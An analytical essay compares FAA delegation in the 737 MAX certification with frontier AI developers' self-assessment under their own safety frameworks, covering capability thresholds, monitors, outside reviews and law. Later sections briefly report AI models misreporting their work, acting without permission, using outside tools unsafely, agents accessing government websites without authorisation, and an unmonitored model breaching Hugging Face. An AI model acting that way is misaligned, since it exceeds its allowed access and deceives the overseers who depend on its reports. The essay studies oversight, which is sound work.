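The review after the crashes is good evidence that EASA's engineers can find a manufacturer's mistakes when they look hard. It is weak evidence for the DOA model, which normally relies on trusting the manufacturer, because EASA took little on trust in those 20 months. The grounded fleet and worldwide attention also strengthened its position. The FAA, too, examined the last two MAX models much more closely than the first.

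Accident statistics are also a poor way to compare the two systems, because airliners are sold in both markets and generally need approval from both the FAA and EASA, whether they were designed in Europe or by Boeing. A fairer comparison would count the errors that company checkers missed on projects of similar difficulty under each system, including those that the regulator later caught. Regulators would have to collect those figures themselves, since most such errors never cause an accident.

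Europe's criteria for closer review are public and fairly specific, an advantage that doesn't depend on such figures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found it unclear how anyone chose which items to present to the FAA office overseeing Boeing, and noted that other authorities had published guidelines based on criticality, novelty or past experience. With published criteria, an EASA engineer can challenge a company's claim that a function is routine, and an investigator can later see which judgement was wrong. The engineer still needs an accurate description of the function, and in both systems the manufacturer supplies it.

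## Did delegation itself fail, or only Boeing's use of it?

Members of Congress were asking this question decades before the MAX. The Special Committee recounts that in 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the NTSB, however, thought the problems his agency had seen came mostly from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the idea itself. Congress kept the system. After the MAX crashes, official inquiries disagreed in much the same way, although they agreed on many of the facts, including that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process.

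### The case for blaming Boeing's use of it

The Special Committee made the fullest case for delegation. It called the FAA's use of it "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling the system. It argued that company engineers who act for the FAA add expertise to the review of a design. An engineer in a company's unit needs eight years of relevant experience, and the administrator who runs the unit needs at least five years of working with the FAA on similar projects. Companies must also shield the unit from schedule and budget pressure. The committee thought "self-certification" was the wrong name for this system, but acknowledged that commercial priorities could still conflict with safety.

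The Special Committee's best evidence comes from MCAS itself. The FAA at first kept 58 of the 93 certification plans, including the one for the flight controls, which covered MCAS. According to the committee, it let Boeing's unit certify the flight control system only after several years of design review and discussion. FAA engineers were therefore responsible for MCAS for much of the project and did not see the danger, which counts against the view that the FAA simply needed to delegate less. How much it counts depends on when the FAA handed over the flight controls, because Boeing expanded MCAS in March 2016, a year before certification. If the handover came later, FAA engineers missed the danger in the version involved in the crashes, but if it came earlier, they had reviewed only the gentler version.

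The committee was in a poor position to test this defence. It described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and it was instructed to review the process, not to evaluate the aircraft or any of the assumptions behind its certification. It worked from interviews, briefings and site visits, and did not go through the emails in which Boeing's staff discussed MCAS. People probably speak more freely to a panel that isn't looking for a culprit, but they are less likely to volunteer things they regret. When the committee found that the FAA had "acted appropriately" in deciding how closely to involve itself, it meant roughly that the FAA had followed its guidance. It had not asked whether it was reasonable to expect pilots to react within four seconds, and without knowing that, it is hard to know whether the FAA was involved enough.

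Even by this friendly account, Boeing and the FAA both flew the MAX with MCAS working and with MCAS inoperative. Neither test shows what happens when the software works but the sensor feeding it is wrong, as happened in both accidents. Boeing did analyse unwanted activation, but the FAA's rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for a mechanical failure combined with a human one, so that gap would have existed whoever signed the findings.

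### The case for blaming the system

In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, published its own review. The auditors agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but they thought the process itself was flawed. It had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

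The auditors' reading of the shared fact is better. A certification process exists to catch a manufacturer's mistakes, including honest ones. If two parties can follow it in full and still approve a dangerous design, the process itself is flawed, however badly the manufacturer also behaved.

It is less clear how much of that fault lies in delegation. Several of the auditors' findings, such as poor communication and guidance that did not properly address new technology in old aircraft, would also be problems for a regulator that did all the work itself. The finding most relevant to delegation is that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Aviacionaldia, relaying a Reuters report, quotes the auditors on "instances" in which the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it on the FAA's behalf. In those cases Boeing lacked even the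 modest safeguard of having a different employee approve the design.

The auditors also found weaknesses in the FAA's supervision of the unit. The agency had not yet begun to base its oversight of ODAs on risk, and the engineers in its Boeing office struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing the company. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) had already noted that Boeing, the FAA and the auditors were all identifying problems related to the ODA programme while the FAA was certifying the MAX. In October 2015 the auditors had recommended that the FAA develop tools to help its staff target their oversight of ODAs, but more than five years later the FAA had not finished doing so.

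The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit. According to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the auditors thought much work remained even after the changes the agency had made since the crashes. The OIG still lists two recommendations as open. One asks the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule. The other asks for formal records of approvals and flight tests from the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate a new aircraft. That group turned out to be important in the criminal case against Boeing.

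The staff of the Senate Commerce Committee had judged the FAA more harshly in December 2020. Over twenty months they heard from 57 whistleblowers and read about 13,000 pages of documents, though the Transportation Department let them interview only ten of the 21 FAA employees they asked for. Most of the whistleblowers said that FAA managers favoured the companies they regulated and failed to support their own inspectors. The staff agreed, and also found that the agency retaliated against employees who reported safety problems.

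Certification of the MAX was "not the focus" of the Senate inquiry, and the staff said they could not determine how much these wider problems had contributed to it. Their findings are still useful because many concern work that did not involve ODA. In a case that became public in 2008, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA let the airline keep flying them for eight days, on 1,451 flights, and inspectors later found dangerous cracks in five. The OIG attributed this partly to an "overly collaborative" relationship between the agency and the airline. If FAA managers deferred to an airline that their own inspectors supervised, ending delegation to Boeing would not have been enough to stop them from deferring to the company.

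### Would closer FAA review have caught MCAS?

Experts seem to have given opposite answers on whether delegation itself failed. The experts the Special Committee interviewed thought that a new type certificate would not have made the MAX safer. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. That discovery would very likely have led to a safer design.

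Both answers could be right, because they are about different changes. A new certificate would have made the FAA look at more of the aircraft, mostly at parts that had flown for years. The international panel considered what would have happened if engineers with better information had reviewed MCAS. On that view, the FAA lacked an up-to-date safety assessment that gave the 2.5-degree limit and explained what a single faulty sensor could do.

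If FAA engineers had made every finding on MCAS themselves but received the same documents, they would probably still have missed the problem. The FAA was in fact responsible for the flight controls for several years, and the assumption about pilots that most needed challenging came from its own guidance.

A simulator test that the FAA ran in July 2019, four months after the Ethiopian crash, gives further reason for doubt. It measured how quickly pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. According to a whistleblower, an FAA safety inspector, Boeing officials reminded the pilots just beforehand to "get right on that pickle switch", meaning the trim switch that counters MCAS. One FAA pilot, from the office that certifies designs, reacted in about four seconds. The other, from the group that evaluates pilot training, took about sixteen. By then, the version of MCAS the FAA certified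 in 2017 would already have moved the stabilizer to its limit.

The same inspector had also tested three airline crews on a runaway stabilizer in a simulator of the older 737 NG, which has no MCAS. All three recovered, but they took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it.

The numbers are tiny, and one inspector's informal trial is not a study. A second FAA employee confirmed the account of the July test to the Senate staff, but department lawyers stopped the employee whom the staff believed to be the slower pilot from answering questions about it. The staff concluded that the FAA and Boeing had settled on the result in advance and seemed to be covering up important information. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the reminder before the test was improper coaching but could have been a careless habit. Either way,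 Boeing managed to influence the FAA's own test, with the FAA's own pilots, while the whole industry was watching.

Boeing's delegated engineers had asked some of the right questions, about a single faulty sensor in 2015 and about repeated activations in 2016. Defenders of delegation can say this confirms their prediction that the people closest to the design would spot weaknesses the FAA missed. Critics can reply that these engineers represented the FAA, yet the FAA never heard from them. The Special Committee sensibly recommended that the FAA clarify how and when its specialists and the members of company units should talk directly about technical concerns, though it is rather surprising that this guidance was missing.

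### The criminal case

The clearest case of a Boeing employee misinforming the FAA about MCAS involved a decision that the FAA had not delegated. For each new airliner, an FAA panel called a Flight Standardization Board decides how much training pilots need, and the MAX's board consisted of FAA staff. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could move to the MAX after "Level B" training, which consists of documents and computer lessons with no simulator time.

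Two FAA employees told the Senate staff that the board had known of MCAS early on and had dropped it from consideration at the request of Boeing's chief technical pilot. The pilot had told the FAA in March 2016 that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. That November he told a colleague that it was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he reminded an FAA employee that they had agreed to delete MCAS from the board's draft report, again saying that it operated far outside normal flight.

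Prosecutors later charged the pilot with fraud, and a federal jury acquitted him in 2022. The word "unknowingly" suggests that when he first described MCAS to the FAA, nobody had told him about the redesign either. A company can mislead a regulator without any employee intending to lie if the people who talk to the regulator are not the people who changed the design.

The two employees said the FAA board had worked diligently and without pressure from management. Another whistleblower alleged that a senior FAA official had ruled out anything above Level B before any testing, but Senate staff could not substantiate this. The staff did find that some of the board's inspectors had too little training. The more basic weakness is that the board accepted Boeing's reason for ignoring a flight control function.

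In January 2021 the government charged Boeing itself with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. The same day it filed an agreement to defer prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged. The case then went on for more than five years, as the chronology in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* and later court papers show:

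- In October 2022 a judge ruled that relatives of people who died in the crashes were victims of Boeing's crime, because the conspiracy had directly harmed them.
- In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) by the lawyer who represented the families notes that the agreement had been two days from expiring when the door plug came off in January.
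- Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal in December 2024.
- In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid 1.1 billion dollars and took remedial steps. The judge dismissed the charge that November.
- On 31 March 2026, in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), appeal judges turned down the families' challenge. They held that they had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public. The families asked the full court to take up the case two weeks later, according to Chiem (2026), in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*.

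Boeing has paid heavily but has not been convicted, and no jury has heard the case against the company. The alleged facts rest on what Boeing admitted in an agreement it later broke.

The appeal judges also wrote, in passing, that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused the crashes. That would make the training decision the decisive failure and delegation almost irrelevant, but unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and the Ethiopian aircraft still crashed four months later. Better training would have improved the crews' chances, but it would not have changed a design in which one bad sensor could activate MCAS.

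Boeing once blamed the pilots even more. In May 2019 its representatives told Senate staff that the crashes would probably never have happened to crews trained in the United States. The Special Committee noted that US flight data contained no case of runaway trim on a MAX, so no American airline crew had faced the problem and the record does not support Boeing's claim. But *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Boeing had admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash at a civil trial.

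The training decision shows that moving a judgement from company employees to government employees does not protect it from a wrong or dishonest description. An FAA reviewer, a European one and a Boeing representative would all start from what the company tells them. A regulator can guard against this by producing some of its own evidence. If the board had asked to see MCAS misfire in a simulator, the pilot's description would have mattered much less. This takes time and someone who knows what to ask for, but it works equally well whether or not the regulator delegates the finding.

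Delegation can still affect how long a company gets away with concealment. On more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft, a cockpit alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing discovered this, kept building aircraft that way in breach of the approved design, and hid it from the FAA, airlines and pilots for over a year, according to a letter to the department's auditors from two House committee leaders, DeFazio and Larsen. At the time, Boeing's own representatives could issue the certificates confirming that each finished MAX matched its design. They may have signed in good faith, but employees who act for the FAA inside the factory are of little use if the company hides such defects from them, or if they know and keep quiet. DeFazio and Larsen also accused the FAA of refusing to act on the apparent misconduct, and changing who signs the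 certificates would not fix that.

### Three claims about delegation

People who say the MAX discredits delegation may mean that delegation is unsafe in itself, unsafe without a capable overseer, or unsafe when the company is under commercial pressure. The evidence bears quite differently on each claim.

The 737 MAX case gives little support to the idea that delegation is unsafe in itself. The FAA kept responsibility for approving the flight controls for years and for the training decision throughout, and both went wrong. Company representatives saw weaknesses in MCAS that FAA engineers missed. Flying also became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated some of its work, and Canada and Europe use versions of the same system. This safety record doesn't prove that delegation is harmless, but if delegation were dangerous whatever the regulator did, there would probably be more sign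 of it by now.

The claim about capable oversight is much better supported. The Inspector General, the international panel and the Senate staff worked from different evidence, and all found that the FAA did not know enough or did not push hard enough. The Special Committee, which viewed the system most favorably, still made its approval depend on effective standards and oversight. One objection is that a weak regulator is unsafe with or without delegation, as the Southwest and training cases suggest, so the claim may not be about delegation at all.

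Delegation does seem to weaken an already weak overseer, though. An FAA order that the Special Committee quotes tells staff that the value of the agency's involvement "decreases when appropriate trust and designee capability exists". This is a sensible way to allocate scarce engineers, but the FAA learns whether its trust is justified mainly by checking the company's work, and the order tells it to check less as trust grows. A regulator with few specialists will therefore find out late that a company no longer deserves the trust it earned on earlier aircraft. Something like this probably happened with Boeing, although nobody has shown that the FAA would have been more alert if it had never delegated.

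The claim about commercial pressure is the hardest to judge. There is plenty of evidence of pressure at Boeing. A separate Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers describes "relentless" schedule pressure on the MAX's production staff, and says that managers did not listen to specialist engineers during certification of the MAX and the 787. It also says that the FAA was investigating continued undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. Pressure would help explain why Boeing's doubtful judgements about how novel MCAS was, how severe its effects could be and whether pilots needed to know about it all favoured the option that saved time and money.

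But every manufacturer has schedules and competitors, so if commercial pressure were enough to make delegation unsafe, it would be unsafe everywhere, and that claim held up worst. A more careful claim is that the more pressure a company is under, the more independent checking it needs. The MAX fits this claim well, but testing it would take a comparison with other companies' units, which the main inquiries don't provide. The 2021 audit and the expert panel that reported in 2024 both examined Boeing's unit. The auditors' 2015 recommendation concerned the FAA's oversight of ODAs generally, so the weak supervision was probably not confined to Boeing. The Senate staff also suspected that an FAA inspector had not been candid about completing the training required to qualify on a Gulfstream jet. Both are faults in the FAA, and they leave open whether engineers at Gulfstream, General Electric or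 anywhere else have approved a mistake as serious as MCAS.

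## How do frontier AI developers assess their own systems, and who checks them?

An AI company decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, and in most places no official has to agree. A Boeing engineer's signed finding of compliance, by contrast, belonged to the FAA, which could reverse it. AI companies usually work from their own written policies, called safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. In May 2024, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version.

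### Choosing the dangers and drawing the lines

Each company chooses which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A "High" capability would make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one would open new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and while it is still developing a model with a Critical one.

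Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems that could commit sabotage in sensitive settings, and one covers the automation of research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which are one of OpenAI's categories. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise defines levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without extra precautions.

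Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. But to apply this second test, Anthropic itself must estimate how fast the field would have moved without help from AI and judge whether automation plausibly explains the difference.

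Anthropic also decides when to change its own rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Outsiders can read each version and a log of the changes, but they have no say in what changes. An aircraft manufacturer also proposes the rules its design must meet, but the FAA decides whether to accept them.

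Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do when a model reaches a capability threshold. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it separated the plans it would follow whatever its rivals did from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, and the company says it would still strongly consider a pause. But Anthropic itself decided that competition justified a weaker promise, a decision a regulator would normally make.

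### Testing the model and its safeguards

The company's staff then test the model, mostly by giving it tasks that resemble the dangerous work. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the model and draft a report, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise. The companies also commission outside tests, but they decide who runs them and how much the testers see.

Tests can understate what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) admitted in a review of its first year under the policy that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought it had probably not seriously underestimated its models. In February 2026 it decided that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and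 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Next the company judges its safeguards, which include classifiers that scan conversations for dangerous content and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should have a "strong argument" that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is something like an aircraft manufacturer's showing of compliance, except that the AI company itself decides whether its argument is strong enough.

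In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed safeguards that had not been running. Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

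OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI requires it when models above a certain capability level use tools during training or evaluation. Reserving an expensive safeguard for more capable models is sensible, but OpenAI relies on its own estimate of capability, so it will watch a model less closely if it underestimates what that model can do.

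Both companies deserve some credit for telling the public, since an outsider without access to their internal records probably would not have noticed either gap.

### Who decides, and what outsiders get to read

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

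Google (2026) says that an internal body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases. A review of Google's latest framework calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

Outsiders may struggle to find out even who does this work. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

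When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and some it uses only internally. It can redact confidential material but must disclose the redactions. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report breaches of its safety policy.

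Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, and the company's leaders or the trust judge that the redactions leave out something important. Anthropic's own conclusion about the threshold, which an outside reviewer would most want to check, therefore helps determine whether a review is required. The trust can request a review regardless, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Separately, about once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Like the FAA's audits of a company unit, that check does not assess the technical conclusions.

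Anthropic has let the evaluation group METR review parts of its reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether that affected the findings.

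These reviews are good evidence that a well-informed outsider can add something, because METR disagreed with the company on important points. But the later one came out on 5 November and covered models as of 15 July, so it couldn't influence most of the decisions made in between. That month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part.

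### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less consistently honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

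Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

Neither fault is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI seems to have held the model back under a separate standard for alignment (how well a model does what people want), not because it had crossed a published capability threshold. That is to the company's credit, since a developer that followed only its written thresholds might have released the model. It also means that outsiders had no published threshold to compare the decision against.

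Outsiders could verify little. They could see that October passed without a launch, and a named official gave specific reasons, but Beaumont's account contains no test scores and names neither the tests nor any outside evaluator. Without the scores, nobody outside could tell how far the model fell short, or whether models that OpenAI had already released would have met the same bar. Outside researchers can test a released model for dishonesty, but this one stayed inside the company. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", but outsiders have even less evidence about use within the company.

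The simplest explanation for giving up a flagship model weeks before its launch is probably that the test results worried people. A sceptic might point to the timing, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, but a flagship model is a lot to give up just to look responsible. The case is decent evidence that internal testing can stop a release, though it doesn't show how often testing should have stopped one and did not.

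On the same day OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI calls on developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be hard. In November it described its safeguards for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. That month it also released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, having again decided for itself that the model was ready.

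### What the law requires

GovAI notes that the main laws on frontier AI built on company frameworks. This helps explain why the laws mostly require companies to do and disclose what the leading ones were already doing.

| Rule or body | Position in December 2026 | Outside check or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | Self-assessment and reporting, though the European Commission may run its own evaluation |
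| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Self-assessment for most, an outside body for some |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, and due to take effect in January 2027 | Disclosure |
| US federal law | No general statute on frontier models | Neither |
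| UK and US government institutes | Testing by agreement | Outside tests, if the company consents |

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but need not hire an outside evaluator. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

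The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It goes further than the act. Companies that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code is now the closest thing to a compulsory outside check on frontier models, but the company chooses the evaluator, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before release.

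OpenAI explains how it meets the European and Californian rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced in May (OpenAI, 2026). The separate Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could in principle count as dangerous under one document and not the other.

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, whatever the underlying model. For most of them, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and puts the EU's CE mark on it. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

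Internal control resembles the declaration that a European aircraft designer signs in its own name, except that the aircraft designer still needs a certificate from EASA afterwards. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

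California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. The legislature dropped a requirement in an earlier draft for annual independent audits starting in 2030.

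A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the easiest way to avoid a penalty may be to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but will set a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act doesn't require an outside audit either.

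Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which put pressure on the states' disclosure rules but did not replace them. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

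Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for risks such as helping users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 around the time of release. Their access depends on agreements with the developers, and neither institute can block a release.

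The British institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and its budget was about 66 million pounds a year. Its American counterpart started with much less, up to 10 million dollars from Congress in 2024. The FAA's certification staff is far larger than the British institute's, but it handles thousands of approvals while the institutes look at a handful of models, so the difference in size slightly overstates the FAA's advantage. An institute with 100 good engineers could do a lot if companies had to answer its questions. The institutes' lack of that power is probably a bigger handicap than their staff numbers.

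### No approval to delegate

In aviation, the regulator delegates a power that it holds and can take back. The FAA took it back when it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates. In most places, no public body has the power to approve frontier models, so developers' employees make no official findings and don't represent a regulator when they disagree with their managers.

Aircraft and AI rules differ in who has to act when there is doubt. If the FAA is unsure about an airliner, it can withhold the certificate, and the manufacturer has to persuade it. A company may already be selling an AI model when the European Commission begins to doubt it, and the Commission then has to investigate and order a restriction or a recall. California's attorney general can sue only after a company has broken the law.

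A developer can also pause and resume releases on its own authority. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic may be right to pause and right when it resumes, but no outside body has to agree that the measures have caught up.

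Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the best way to put its recommendations into practice would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Such bodies have been proposed, but for now each developer decides whether its own safety argument is adequate.

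## Which of the 737 MAX failures could recur in AI self-assessment?

Writers on AI have cited the 737 MAX since at least January 2020, less than a year after the second crash. Most mention it briefly before recommending some kind of check on AI companies. Some of Boeing's failures have already happened at AI companies, while others only look likely.

### Who draws the comparison, and what they conclude

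Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, suspected that the crashes happened because the FAA had delegated so much of its oversight to Boeing. They traced the weakness to well before the MAX, citing a 2015 government audit that found one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who worked on the agency's behalf, and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. They concluded that governments should give such checks to independent private regulators rather than to the companies themselves, and should supervise those regulators properly. They wrote this before the House committee and the Inspector General had reported on the MAX.

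*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart, White and colleagues, 2020) draws the lesson from the crashes that "safety is never finished" and that complex systems drift towards danger without constant vigilance. It proposes a method for companies to audit their own algorithms. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a scheme for government approval of frontier models, cites press reports that Boeing pushed the FAA to relax its requirements for crew alerts. Because the FAA was itself running an approval scheme, these reports are also a warning about such schemes.

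*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how the parts of an AI system fit together, opens by presenting the crashes as a warning to the AI community. The case also appears in opinion writing, including a post by Forum AI, which evaluates models for political bias and wants private certifiers.

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest use of the 737 MAX case. They borrow the idea of "normalization of deviance" from studies of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It describes how an organisation comes to accept a departure from its safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. They find four causes of this drift in the MAX case and two earlier disasters: pressure to produce, false comfort from past success, information that gets stuck inside the organisation, and oversight that loses its independence. They then draw a parallel between each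 cause and conditions at AI companies. They admit that these parallels are weak evidence, since "consistency is not proof", and that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than Boeing or NASA were at a comparable stage.

People have used the same two crashes to argue for internal audits, private regulators and government approval, so the crashes can't be strong evidence for any one of these remedies over the others. Some of these arguments also rely on figures that sound worse than they are. Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing self-certified 96 percent of the MAX's parts, but the FAA initially kept responsibility for more than half of the certification plans, and a tally of parts counts a seat bracket the same as a flight control.

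The grades below are based on evidence about AI developers, not on similarity to the 737 MAX case. A failure is "documented" if public evidence shows it happening, "plausible" if the conditions for it exist but there is no clear case, and "unsupported" if only the analogy suggests it.

| Failure in the MAX case | Grade for AI developers |
|---|---|
| The maker decides what counts as new | Documented |
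| Designers rely on an untested human response | Plausible |
| The overseer sees a summary, not the analysis | Documented |
| Assessors work under pressure or fear consequences | Documented for outside testers, plausible for staff |
| The overseer has too few experts | Plausible |
| Following the written rule replaces judging safety | Plausible |
| The maker reports known problems late | Documented |

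None of the seven is simply unsupported, but stronger versions of several are.

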